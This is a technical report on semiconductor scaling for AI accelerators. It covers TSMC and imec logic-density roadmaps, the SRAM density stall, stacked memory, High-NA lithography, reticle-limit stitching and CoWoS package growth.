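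TSMC's density figures for A14 have stayed steady so far. In April 2025, the company promised more than 20% higher logic density than N2. Its paper for a December 2026 conference gives a density gain of about 20% for the whole chip, according to 凤凰网's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026). Shilov's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reports that chip designers can already start work on A14 products.

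The production dates are uncertain, and sources differ on A16. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (VLSI Symposium, 2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for the start of A16 mass production. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in April that the process would be ready in 2026 but that volume production for customers would begin in 2027. TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*).

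### Density growth per year

Annual growth depends on the size of each step and on the time between steps.

| Step | Gain in logic density | Years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5, as claimed | 1.84× | 2 | 36% |
| N7 to N5, as measured | 1.52× | 2 | 23% |
| N5 to N3E | 1.6× | 3.5 | 14% |
| N3E to N2 (estimate) | 1.15–1.2× | 2 | 7–10% |
| N2 to A14 | 1.23× | 3 | 7% |
| N2 to A13 | 1.30× | 4 | 7% |

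N3E's density gain over N5 was as large as N5's gain over its predecessor, but N3E was delayed. If it had arrived two years after N5, density would have grown by 26% a year instead of 14%. TSMC's original 3-nanometre process entered production in late 2022, but it was expensive and prone to defects, and most customers waited for N3E.

With A14, the steps also get smaller. A gain of 1.23 times works out to 11% a year over two years, but only 7% a year over three, so smaller steps explain most of the fall from 23% and longer gaps explain the rest. The gaps are unlikely to shorten soon. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that advanced processes keep getting more complex, according to TechNews 科技新報's *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026).

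TSMC now plans a new process every year for phones and other consumer devices, and every two years for AI and other heavy computing. A16 and A12 are the AI processes, while A14 and A13 are mainly for phones. Rubin's process, N3P, has about 4% higher chip density than N3E. TSMC has given no figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. In that case, an accelerator on A12 would fit 42% to 46% more transistors into the same area than Rubin does. That gain is smaller than the 60% Rubin gained over Blackwell, and works out at 7% to 8% a year from N3P's start of production in 2024 to A12's in 2029.

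Denser transistors have also stopped getting much cheaper. Patel and Ahmad estimated that an N3E wafer cost about 35% more than an N5 wafer. A typical chip would be 1.3 times as dense on N3E as on N5, so each transistor would cost slightly more.

### What stops transistors from shrinking

A transistor's gate controls whether current flows through a channel from the source to the drain. The gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next, has to have room for the gate, an insulating spacer on either side and a metal contact to the source or drain. If the gate is 12 nanometres long, a pitch of 48 nanometres leaves 36 for the spacers and contact, and a pitch of 42 leaves 30.

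#### Leakage and tunnelling

In a short channel, the drain's electric field reaches far enough to weaken the gate's control, so current leaks through when the transistor should be off. In an even shorter channel, electrons can pass through the energy barrier that should block them by quantum tunnelling, which grows exponentially as the barrier gets thinner.

Making the channel thinner reduces leakage, up to a point, because it brings all of the channel closer to the gate. When Intel tested experimental transistors with gates 6 nanometres long, thinning the channel below 4 nanometres improved the gate's control very little, Semiconductor Digest reports. Below about 3 nanometres, electrons also scatter off the channel's surfaces, which reduces the current, according to the technology writer Lammers. Gates can still get shorter, but the spacers and contacts also have to fit, which limits how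 small the pitch can get.

#### Contacts and wires

A narrower contact has higher resistance because current has less area to flow through. Wires have a similar problem. Copper wires need a lining to keep copper atoms out of the surrounding insulation, and the lining can't shrink in proportion to the wire. If the lining takes up 2 nanometres on each side, narrowing a wire from 11 to 8 nanometres (27%) narrows the copper inside it from 7 to 4 nanometres (43%). Electrons also scatter more often off the walls of a thin wire, which raises its resistance further.

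IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), a chapter of an industry forecast called the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), reported that wire resistance had begun to rise exponentially. It forecast the effect on clock rates, which would rise from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025, then fall to 2.9 GHz by 2034. A new process might therefore give designers more transistors but no increase in clock rate. TSMC is working on wires with lower resistance and on air gaps between them, which reduce the charge each wire has to carry (Nenni, *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026*, 2026).

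#### Random variation in printing

Lithography machines print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from the previous generation of machines, so the same dose of energy contains far fewer photons. The number that lands on any one spot varies randomly, typically by the square root of the average.

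A spot that absorbs 400 photons on average will typically be off by 20, or 5%. At the same dose, a spot half as wide and half as tall absorbs only 100 on average and will typically be off by 10, or 10%. This larger relative error makes the edges of lines rougher, and a few of the billions of contacts may fail to open or may merge with their neighbours. A higher dose reduces the relative error, but each wafer then takes longer to print.

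### How chipmakers are getting round the obstacles

#### Nanosheets

Until recently, the most advanced transistors had channels shaped like upright fins, with the gate wrapped around three sides. In a nanosheet transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. This gives the gate better control, so the channel can be shorter without leaking. Designers can also choose wide sheets for more current or narrow ones for lower power.

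N2, TSMC's first process with nanosheets, entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). N2 increases chip density by a factor of more than 1.15, but the share due to nanosheets is unknown. TSMC's A14 process uses second-generation nanosheets. Imec expects ordinary nanosheets to remain practical until about 2030 or 2031, when its A10 process is due.

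#### Power from the back of the wafer

In most chips, power reaches the transistors from the front, through 15 or more layers of wiring. The power lines take up space that signal wires could use, and some of the power turns into heat on the way. Chipmakers can instead deliver power through the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front.

TSMC's A16 is essentially N2P with backside power added, so comparing the two largely isolates the benefit of backside power. A16 offers 7% to 10% higher chip density, along with 8% to 10% more speed or 15% to 20% less power. Power lines can move to the back only once, so later processes won't get the same gain again. However, imec expects some signal wires to move to the back as well from A14 onwards, and TSMC plans to refine its backside wiring in A12.

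#### Stacked transistors

Logic circuits need transistors of two complementary types, n-type and p-type, which normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. The pair then takes up less of the cell's height, even if the spacing between gates and between wires doesn't change. Intel's experiments suggest that this can make logic circuits 30% to 50% smaller, or 1.4 to 2 times as dense.

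Laboratories have made good progress with stacked transistors. TSMC reported in 2024 that it had used them to build a working inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits, at a gate pitch of 48 nanometres. The programme of the June 2026 VLSI Symposium included stacked inverters from Intel at 45 nanometres and stacked transistors from Samsung at 42, the pitch that imec's roadmap calls for in the 2030s. However, an inverter needs only two transistors, and manufacturers would have to make more than a hundred billion for each accelerator at a price that customers will pay.

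Imec expects stacked transistors to enter production from about 2033, and channels made of materials only a few atoms thick to follow around 2041. These channels could be shorter than silicon ones without leaking as much current.

#### Finer lithography

The resolution of a lithography machine depends on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can collect. Today's standard EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33 and can print features as small as 13 nanometres. High-NA machines, with an aperture of 0.55, can print features as small as 8 nanometres, although each exposure covers a smaller area.

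Factories can print finer patterns than one exposure allows by exposing the wafer several times. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, an imec presentation by Samavedam, puts the single-exposure limit of standard machines at a pitch of 28 to 32 nanometres. The wires in imec's version of N2 have a pitch of only 22 nanometres. High-NA machines can print such wires in one exposure, which simplifies production but does not by itself make the design denser.

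That is why chipmakers disagree about when to buy High-NA machines. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process, starting in 2027 or 2028. TSMC has no plans to use them through 2029, and Zhang said that its engineers keep finding ways to shrink transistors without them. The machines may become harder to avoid in the 2030s. imec expects wires to be 12 to 16 nanometres apart by 2038, which may require a further generation of machines with a numerical aperture of 0.75.

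### Does scaling end around 2030?

The IRDS is often on the pessimistic side. An early IRDS white paper predicted that traditional scaling would end by about 2024 because there would be no room left for contacts between the gates, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. The 2020 edition of the roadmap moved the date to about 2028. TSMC has published a roadmap to 2029, and imec one to 2041. The table shows imec's figures up to 2038, with the density gain calculated from gate pitch and cell height.

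| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Density gain over previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 1.26× |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1.38× |

Imec's density gain for A14 almost exactly matches TSMC's figure of 1.23. Density rises 3.2-fold over the roadmap's full 12 years, or about 10% a year.

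The two camps barely disagree about spacing. In imec's roadmap, the gate pitch stops shrinking after A10 and stays at 42 nanometres for about five years, so the IRDS's forecast for 2028 was only two or three years early. Even the prediction for 2024 was close for gates, since TSMC reached a pitch of 45 nanometres with its first 3-nanometre process in 2022 and imec's roadmap still has 45 nanometres for A14 in 2028.

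Density can keep rising because cells get shorter. From the A10 node to A7, the entire gain comes from removing one track from the cell, which stacked transistors would help to do. Gates get no closer together, and neither do wires, whose pitch (cell height divided by the number of tracks) is 17.8 nanometres at both nodes.

The 2020 edition of the IRDS similarly forecast a move to 3D designs after 2028, with full-chip area improving by an average of 28% per node until 2034. If that means five successive 28% reductions over 14 years, density would grow by about 12% a year. This is faster than imec now expects, even though people cite the IRDS as evidence that scaling is about to end. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi (2024) also conclude in *Future Perspectives of CMOS Logic Innovation Beyond 2nm* that progress may slow but will not stop soon.

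The main dispute is whether stacked transistors will arrive on time and at an acceptable cost. In Stanford slides dated January 2026, the computer architect John Hennessy called 3D construction within a single chip impractical because of the processing steps it would need. Imec's plans have also become less ambitious. Samavedam's slides, which are undated but appear to be several years old, gave gate pitches of 42 to 45 nanometres for the 2-nanometre generation and 36 to 40 for A7. The current roadmap gives 48 and 42 nanometres, respectively.

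If stacking never becomes practical and nothing replaces it, logic density might stop at about 1.5 times N2's level, which imec expects A10 to reach around 2030. If stacking works but A7 slips from 2033 to 2036, density growth from N2 to A7 would fall from 9.5% to 6.6% a year. Growth of 7% to 10% a year is a reasonable estimate up to 2030, and the lower end is safer because it is based on TSMC's production plans. After 2030, imec's 10% is better treated as a target than as a central forecast.

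## Why has on-chip memory almost stopped shrinking?

Logic is still getting about 7% to 12% denser each year, but the memory built into the same dies has hardly shrunk since 2020. TSMC's smallest memory cell covers 0.021 square micrometres on both its N5 process and N2, which entered production in late 2025. The small gains since N5 have come mostly from the circuits around the cells. This affects an accelerator's speed on real work more than its peak FLOP/s.

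### What accelerators use SRAM for

On-chip memory is mostly static random-access memory, or SRAM. An accelerator keeps most of its data in DRAM, the denser memory in the HBM stacks beside the compute dies. According to TSMC's *Memory*, DRAM is about ten times slower than SRAM because it needs constant refreshing. The accelerator therefore copies the numbers it is working on into SRAM and uses them many times before fetching more. Some SRAM sits right next to the arithmetic circuits, and some forms a larger cache that the whole die shares.

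Matrix multiplication shows how much SRAM this takes. Suppose a chip computes a square block of the result, b numbers on each side, and keeps the running totals in SRAM. Each step fetches 2b new numbers and performs 2b² operations, or b operations per number fetched. Because there are b² running totals, doubling the operations per number fetched requires four times as much SRAM for the totals.

At 4 bits, Blackwell can perform 1,250 operations in the time its HBM delivers one byte, and Rubin can perform about 1,820. By the rule above, Rubin needs about 2.1 times as much SRAM for running totals as Blackwell to keep its arithmetic units busy. At 16 bits, the number of operations per byte fell from about 310 on Blackwell to 210 on Rubin, because HBM bandwidth rose faster than arithmetic throughput. Faster HBM can therefore make up for some missing SRAM.

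### How the six-transistor cell works

A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the loop has two stable states and stays in one of them while the power is on. Each inverter has a pull-up transistor, which connects it to the supply voltage, and a pull-down transistor, which connects it to ground. The other two transistors, the pass gates, connect the two sides of the loop to a pair of wires called bitlines. Another wire, the wordline, opens the pass gates of a whole row of cells at once.

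To read a cell, the chip charges both bitlines and switches on the wordline. The side of the cell that holds a 0 starts to drain its bitline, and an amplifier at the end of the column detects the difference. The charge flowing into the cell can flip the bit if the pass gate is too strong relative to the pull-down transistor. To write, the chip forces one bitline to 0, and the pass gate has to overpower the pull-up transistor. The pass gates therefore need to be weak for reading and strong for writing. The best compromise lets the cell work at the lowest voltage, according to an Intel paper quoted by LaPedus (2025) in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*.

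### Why the cell resists shrinking

Until recently, chipmakers used fin-shaped transistors, whose strength depends on how many whole fins they have. Logic cells have become shorter partly because designers removed fins and wiring tracks, but the densest memory cells already use one fin per transistor, so they have no fins left to remove. James adds in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that gates could not get any shorter without losing control of the channel. Nanosheets can have any width, so designers can tune the memory cell's six transistors more finely, but this doesn't by itself make the cell smaller.

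#### Random variation

Two transistors with identical designs never come out quite the same, because the number and position of their atoms differ, so they switch on at different voltages. The spread in these voltages is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the transistor gate's area, so halving the area widens the spread by about 41%. In logic circuits, a signal passes through many logic gates in a row and fast ones partly make up for slow ones, but each memory cell has to work on its own.

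Memory also has so many cells that even rare failures matter. Suppose a chip has 2 billion cells, and a cell fails when its transistors are more than six standard deviations off in the wrong direction. About one cell in a billion will fail, or two on the chip. If the designer shrinks the gates' area by 31%, the spread widens by 20%, and the same margin covers only five standard deviations. Nearly 600 cells will then fail. Spare rows and error-correcting codes can compensate for some failures, but they take up area too.

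#### Minimum voltage

A lower supply voltage narrows the margins for reading and writing, while the variation between cells stays the same. Each memory therefore has a minimum operating voltage, which depends on its worst cells. Raising the voltage would make smaller cells reliable but use much more energy. Designers instead add assist circuits, which briefly change the voltage on a wordline or bitline to make a read safer or a write easier. Some designers also give the memory cells a separate supply from the logic. These measures let chipmakers keep small cells, but the extra circuits take up part of the area saved.

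#### Wires

Every memory cell needs a wordline, two bitlines, power and ground. Each bitline runs past hundreds of cells, and making it narrower raises its resistance, which slows reads. Moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer makes room for logic wiring but helps memory less. According to LaPedus, Intel found that putting its vertical power connections inside the memory cell would make the cell significantly larger.

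### The record from N7 to N2

Memory density depends on the size of each cell and the share of the array that cells fill. Amplifiers, assist circuits and row-selection circuits take up the rest. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, calculates the cells' share for N7 by multiplying cell area by bits per square millimetre, and the same calculation works for later processes.

| Process | Cell area (µm²) | Array density (megabits per mm²) | Share of array filled by cells |
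|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 0.0270 | 25 | 68% |
| TSMC N5 | 0.0210 | 32 | 67% |
| TSMC N3 (first version) | 0.0199 | | |
| TSMC N3E | 0.0210 | 32–35 (estimates) | 67–73% |
| TSMC N2 | 0.0210 | 38.1 | 80% |
| Intel 18A | 0.0210 | 38.1 | 80% |

According to WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022), the memory cell in the first N3 process was 5% smaller than in N5, but N3E returned it to the N5 size. From N5 to N2, array density rose by 19% in about five years, or 3% to 4% a year.

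#### Did N2 shrink the cell?

Before TSMC presented N2 in December 2024, Tom's Hardware reported that N2's memory cell was about 0.0175 square micrometres, 17% smaller than N5's. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) still lists that figure. But Jones, who reviewed the December paper, found no cell size in it. TSMC's abstract for a conference two months later gives 0.021 square micrometres, and IEEE Spectrum (2025) reported the same number from the conference.

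The company's own figure is better, and the other could come from a simple mistake. At 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, cells of 0.0175 square micrometres would fill 67% of the array, the same share as on N5. Someone who knew only the new density and assumed that the surrounding circuits still took up a third of the array would have calculated a cell size of 0.0175 square micrometres.

TSMC reduced that third to about a fifth. Idle cells leak a little current onto the bitline they share, which limited each bitline to 256 cells with fins. Nanosheets have a better ratio of on-current to leakage, so N2 can put 512 cells on a bitline, and the array needs fewer sets of amplifiers. The longer bitlines have more resistance and capacitance, so TSMC had to place some of the write and charging circuits at the far end.

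More Than Moore's list also includes a memory that the design company Synopsys built on TSMC's older 3-nanometre technology, which reaches 38 megabits per square millimetre with a cell of 0.0213 square micrometres. This is further evidence that the density came from the array's layout rather than a smaller cell.

TSMC says memory on N2 is 1.1 times as dense as on the previous process. The previous section's estimate of N2's gain in logic density used 1.2 times. Using 1.1 raises that estimate to about 1.2 to 1.26 times, or 10% to 12% a year instead of 7% to 10%.

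Better layouts can't increase density much more. If the cells filled the whole array, with no amplifiers, density would rise by only another quarter.

#### Intel and the 2026 results

Intel's 18A process has a dense memory cell of 0.021 square micrometres and a faster one of 0.023. These are 12% and 23% smaller than Intel's earlier cells with fins, but they only bring Intel to the size that TSMC reached in 2020. *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology* describes a second Intel memory with almost the same density.

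Results from 2026 show no further gain in density. A new N2 memory from TSMC, listed in the VLSI Symposium programme, stores 37.4 megabits per square millimetre, slightly less than the 2025 design. Its improvements are in energy use, with writes taking up to 15% less power.

The chip designer MediaTek compared the larger, faster memory cells that many caches use. Between N5 and N2, the six-transistor cell shrank by 2% and an eight-transistor cell by 18%, while logic shrank by 40%, according to Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*. They conclude that "SRAM scaling is dead", which is fair for the six-transistor cell, though arrays did improve a little.

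### What this does to a whole die

When only part of a die shrinks, the rest limits the overall gain:

density gain = 1 ÷ (logic share ÷ logic gain + share that does not shrink)

Suppose a die is 60% logic, 30% SRAM and 10% analogue circuits, and each new process makes logic 1.6 times as dense and changes nothing else.

| | Logic area | SRAM area | Analogue area | Total | Density gain | SRAM share |
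|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original die | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1× | 30% |
| After one step | 37.5 | 30 | 10 | 77.5 | 1.29× | 39% |
| After two steps | 23.4 | 30 | 10 | 63.4 | 1.58× | 47% |
| Logic takes no space | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 2.5× | 75% |

Each step improves density by less than the one before, 29% and then 22%, although logic improves by 60% both times. In a similar example from WikiChip that uses actual TSMC processes, SRAM would take up 17.6% of a hypothetical chip on N16 and nearly 30% on the 3-nanometre process.

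TSMC's standard chip mix is only half logic, and WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) describes the SRAM and analogue parts as essentially unchanged from N5 to N3E. In that case, the mix becomes only 1.23 times as dense, although TSMC states a figure of 1.3, which seems to match the table's first step. The previous section's figure of 1.26 allowed for slightly denser analogue circuits.

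Multiplying chip density figures together can also overstate the gain over several processes. If TSMC applies the same mix to every new process, each figure assumes a starting chip that is 30% SRAM. In a real design, SRAM takes up a growing share of the die with each move to a new process. In the example above, multiplying 1.29 by itself gives 1.66, but the die's actual gain over two steps is 1.58.

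### Peak speed and usable speed

Makers of large accelerators usually keep the die near the reticle limit and use a denser process to fit more onto it, so they have to choose how much SRAM to include. The table shows the effect of a single 1.6-fold increase in logic density on a die of fixed size, starting from the 60/30/10 mix.

| | Peak compute | SRAM capacity | SRAM per unit of peak compute |
|---|---|---|---|
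| Everything grows in proportion | 1.29× | 1.29× | 1× |
| SRAM capacity stays the same | 1.6× | 1× | 0.63× |

A designer can therefore get the full benefit of denser logic in peak FLOP/s by letting SRAM per operation fall. But with the same HBM bandwidth, keeping 1.6 times as much arithmetic hardware busy on large matrices would take 2.56 times as much SRAM for running totals, and neither option provides that. Unless HBM bandwidth also rises, some of the new hardware will often sit idle in real workloads, waiting for data.

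How much this matters depends on the workload. Training multiplies large matrices and reuses each number many times, so even a modest amount of SRAM avoids many fetches from HBM. When a model generates text for only a few users, it uses each parameter only a few times per fetch, so HBM bandwidth limits its speed. Somewhat more SRAM would change little because the model is far too large to fit in it.

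#### SRAM on a real accelerator

Microsoft's Maia 200 is a useful test because it has a single compute die near the reticle limit, and Ahmad and colleagues report its SRAM capacity. The die has 272 megabytes, with 80 in local memory and 192 in a second level that the local memories draw on. TSMC makes the die on N3P, a refined version of its N3E process.

At 32 to 35 megabits per square millimetre, 272 megabytes would occupy 62 to 68 square millimetres, or 7% to 8% of a full-size die. The true share is probably higher, since fast memories use larger cells and designers split them into many small blocks, each with its own amplifiers. If Maia's arrays are half as dense as TSMC's best, the share is about 15%. Registers and other small memories may add to that.

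Even 15% is half the SRAM share in the 60/30/10 example. If everything else on the die became 1.6 times as dense, the die as a whole would become 1.53 times as dense with SRAM at 8% of its area, or 1.47 times with SRAM at 15%. Analogue circuits would reduce the gain further, and Maia has many of them because connections to HBM and to other chips line its edges. For this kind of accelerator, the stall in SRAM slows growth but is far from stopping it. WikiChip expects more trouble for AI start-ups whose designs devote much of the die to SRAM.

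### Ways around the problem

#### Cache on another die

Designers can move part of the SRAM to a separate die bonded above or below the compute die. AMD began selling processors with an extra cache die on top in 2022. AMD's MI355X accelerator has a 256-megabyte cache in two base dies under the compute dies. Intel's Clearwater Forest processor keeps its largest cache in base dies and puts its cores, with their smaller caches, on top.

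If designers could move all the SRAM off the 60/30/10 die, logic could expand from 60% of the area to 90%, or 1.5 times as much, without a new manufacturing process. That is about the same gain as TSMC's move from N7 to N5 achieved, but designers can remove the SRAM only once. The real gain would be smaller because local memory has to stay close to the arithmetic circuits.

On Maia 200, only the 192-megabyte second level of memory would be a candidate for moving to a stacked die. Moving it would free 5% to 6% of the main die if the memory arrays match TSMC's best density, or about 11% if they are half as dense. Stacking would therefore help such a chip more by adding cache than by making room for arithmetic units. A cap on the number of accelerators would not discourage adding cache this way, since a package with an extra cache die still counts as one accelerator.

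The vertical connections seem to work well. Intel built a test chip from two bonded dies that share SRAM and have 56 tiles each. Its throughput was almost 40% higher than that of a flat layout, and the bonding had a negligible effect on energy efficiency. However, a stacked cache adds manufacturing cost, and its heat has to leave through the same package.

#### Older processes for memory

Stacking also lets a company use a cheaper process for memory. An N3E wafer costs about 35% more than an N5 wafer, but the densest memory cell is the same size on both, so each bit of SRAM also costs about 35% more on N3E. Even N7's cell is only 29% larger. SemiAnalysis expected many companies to move only their compute dies to 3 nanometres and leave SRAM and analogue circuits on older processes. The MI355X does this, with compute dies on N3P and base dies on an older process. Keeping SRAM on an older process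 saves money, but it adds SRAM to the package only if the designer includes more or larger memory dies.

#### Other kinds of memory cell

Magnetic memory, or MRAM, stores bits in the orientation of tiny magnets and keeps them without power. TSMC's latest version, made on its old N16 process, has a cell of 0.0249 square micrometres and stores 16 megabits per square millimetre, less than half as much as N2's SRAM. A read takes at least 5.5 nanoseconds, or about 13 of Rubin's clock cycles. TSMC tested the memory for a million write cycles, which a cache that rewrote the same cell a thousand times a second would reach in 17 minutes. TSMC intends it for cars and industrial equipment, and it isn't a plausible replacement for an accelerator's cache.

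DRAM on top of the logic looks more promising. An experimental version that SemiAnalysis describes stores 63.7 megabits per square millimetre, 1.7 times as much as N2's SRAM. It is at an early stage, and its supporting circuits still take up the logic area below, which stacking the memory is meant to leave free. At the June 2026 VLSI Symposium, researchers from SAIMEMORY, Intel and other companies were to present eight thin layers of DRAM bonded to a logic die, with a bandwidth of about 0.25 terabits per second per square millimetre. Over a full-size die, that would be about 27 terabytes per second, compared with 19.2 from all of Rubin's HBM. This memory could reduce the need for SRAM if it can tolerate the heat of an accelerator underneath.

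MediaTek has redesigned the SRAM cell. The ordinary six-transistor cell has four transistors of one type and two of the other, which makes it awkward to lay out and requires special manufacturing rules. MediaTek's cell has ten transistors and comes in two versions, one with four n-type and six p-type transistors and one with the reverse. The two versions fit together in a rectangle that stores two bits. The design is 22% to 63% denser than the standard eight-transistor cell and uses over 30% less power for reads and writes. Because it follows the layout rules for logic, it may also keep shrinking when logic does. MediaTek did not compare its density with that of the six-transistor cell, which is still used where capacity matters most.

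Six-transistor memory cells probably won't get much smaller until chipmakers can stack transistors. In June 2026, IBM announced a stacked design with a memory cell of 0.011 square micrometres, about half the size of N2's. More Than Moore estimates that arrays of such cells would store 55 to 59 megabits per square millimetre, roughly 1.5 times as much as N2. IBM expects to bring the technology to market in about five years, so accelerators are unlikely to benefit before 2031.

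## Can larger packages and stacked dies get round the reticle limit?

Logic density is growing by only about 7% to 12% a year, and on-chip memory has almost stopped shrinking, so the quickest way to build a faster accelerator is to put more silicon in each package. Dies can't get much larger because of the reticle limit of about 858 square millimetres. Nvidia got round this limit in 2024 by joining two dies in one package, and TSMC plans packages with room for about ten by 2028. But analysts report that Nvidia has dropped the four-die accelerator it announced for 2027.

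### Why one exposure covers 26 by 33 millimetres

A lithography machine, or scanner, copies a pattern onto a wafer from a mask, also called a reticle, which gives the limit its name. The mask moves through a narrow slit of light while the wafer moves in the opposite direction, so the pattern reaches the wafer strip by strip. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced scanners, explains on its page *Mechanics & mechatronics* that the machine repeats this in almost 100 places on each wafer. The pattern on the mask is larger than its image on the wafer, so the mask has to move faster. It accelerates at up to 15 g, three times the wafer's acceleration.

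*High-NA EUV lithography enabling Moore's law in the next decade* (van Schoot, Troost and colleagues, 2017) gives the maximum pattern size on a standard 6-inch mask as 104 by 132 millimetres. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold in both directions, to 26 by 33 millimetres. The slit limits the width, and the mask limits the length. Printing a larger area would require wider optics, or a longer mask and a machine that can move it.

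### Why High-NA machines print half as much

High-NA machines print finer features because their light reaches the wafer in a wider cone, which also means a wider cone at the mask. An EUV mask is a mirror made of many thin layers, and it reflects well only within a narrow range of angles. With the usual fourfold reduction, raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 would widen the cone at the mask from about 4.7 to 7.9 degrees on either side of its centre.

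ASML and its optics supplier, Zeiss, solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in the scanning direction and fourfold in the other. This narrows the cone in the scanning direction to about 3.9 degrees. But 132 millimetres of mask now cover only 16.5 millimetres of wafer, so one exposure prints 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres.

#### Joining two exposures

A factory using a High-NA machine has to print a larger die in two halves that meet at a seam, a method called stitching. The two exposures never match perfectly in position, dose or focus, so fine lines that cross the seam may fail. Lucas and Ban, in *Tuning Design And Process For High-NA EUV Stitching*, simulated such lines for the design-software company Synopsys. Lines with a pitch of 20 nanometres printed well in one exposure but not reliably across a seam. Lines with a pitch of 26 nanometres printed reliably across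 the seam after the engineers adjusted the masks.

Designers can also keep the finest wiring away from the seam. Lucas and Ban tested this on a block of circuits with a seam region 2 micrometres high. Ordinary layout software produced 1,365 design-rule violations there. Spreading the circuits out near the seam cut this to 386, and applying special wiring rules there left 10. The block's speed and area remained acceptable. Stitching therefore seems practical, although it requires extra design work and tight control of both exposures.

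#### Larger masks

Some manufacturers already work within the smaller field. ASML and Intel announced in September that Intel uses High-NA machines in volume production for some layers of its laptop processors, which are much smaller than AI accelerators (ASML, 2026). Intel's customers can fit their designs into the half-size field or use stitching.

A mask twice as long would restore the full field. In a separate announcement with TSMC, ASML (2026) set targets of 2031 for a pilot line for 12-inch masks and 2033 for production-ready machines. TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in volume in 2030, with today's masks. Nellis reports in *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools* that the larger masks would let High-NA machines print chips as big as today's largest data-centre chips. That would restore the present limit on die size but not raise it. Until the larger masks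 are in use, an accelerator that needs High-NA layers will have to use stitching or smaller dies. A package of smaller dies could still provide as much compute, but it would have to join twice as many of them.

### Blackwell's second die

Nvidia's dies reached the reticle limit years before Blackwell. The die areas in the table come from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a 2024 conference presentation by Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong.

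| Generation | Compute dies | Total die area (mm²) | Share of the limit per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | 1 | 815 | 95% |
| Ampere | 1 | 826 | 96% |
| Hopper | 1 | 814 | 95% |
| Blackwell | 2 | More than 1,600 | At least 93% |

Tirumala and Wong say Nvidia makes each die as large as it can because communication within a die is faster, denser and more energy-efficient than communication between dies. Enlarging a die is therefore better than adding a second one, and Nvidia added a second only when it could not make the first any larger.

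Silicon area per package doubled between Volta in 2017 and Blackwell in 2024, an average of about 10% a year. But area hardly changed for three generations before doubling with Blackwell, and it stayed about the same for Rubin, which NVIDIA also built from two dies at the reticle limit.

Nvidia can double the silicon in a package again, but each doubling is harder because the next takes four dies and the one after that takes eight. If Nvidia added two dies in each generation, the gain in silicon would fall from 100% to 50% and then to 33%. Unlike denser transistors, extra dies don't increase the compute per unit area of silicon. A four-die package needs roughly twice the wafer area of a two-die package and, to keep the same balance of arithmetic and memory, twice the HBM.

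### How a package connects its dies

TSMC's main packaging method for accelerators is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In the original version, CoWoS-S, the dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, which is one large sheet of silicon that carries wiring. Lithography machines print these wires, so an interposer larger than one exposure field needs several exposures stitched together. This is easier than stitching a compute die because the interposer's wires are much coarser.

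In CoWoS-L, small silicon bridges carry the fine wires only where two chips meet, and an organic material fills the rest of the layer. Each bridge is small enough to print in one exposure, however large the package gets. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), based on a B200 taken from a server, identifies the B200 as Nvidia's first package with such bridges.

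### TSMC's plans for larger packages

The industry measures these packages in reticles of 858 square millimetres each. Before Rubin launched, Notebookcheck put Blackwell at 3.3 reticles and Rubin at 4. The other figures in the table come from TSMC, including its April 2025 and April 2026 announcements.

| Year | Package | Size in reticles | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Blackwell | 3.3 | 2 compute dies, 8 HBM stacks |
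| 2026 | Rubin | About 4 | 2 compute dies, 8 HBM stacks |
| 2026 | Largest CoWoS in production | 5.5 | |
| 2027 | Planned CoWoS | 9.5 | 12 or more HBM stacks |
| 2028 | Planned CoWoS | 14 | About 10 compute dies, 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | Planned CoWoS | More than 14 | 24 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | Planned SoW-X, a whole-wafer system | 40 | Up to 64 HBM stacks |

The HBM counts for 2029 come from SemiWiki and from Focus Taiwan, which quotes a TSMC executive. The maximum size would grow by about 44% a year, from Blackwell's 3.3 reticles in 2024 to 14 in 2028. Actual accelerators may grow more slowly. Rubin, for example, takes up about 4 reticles at a time when TSMC can already make 5.5.

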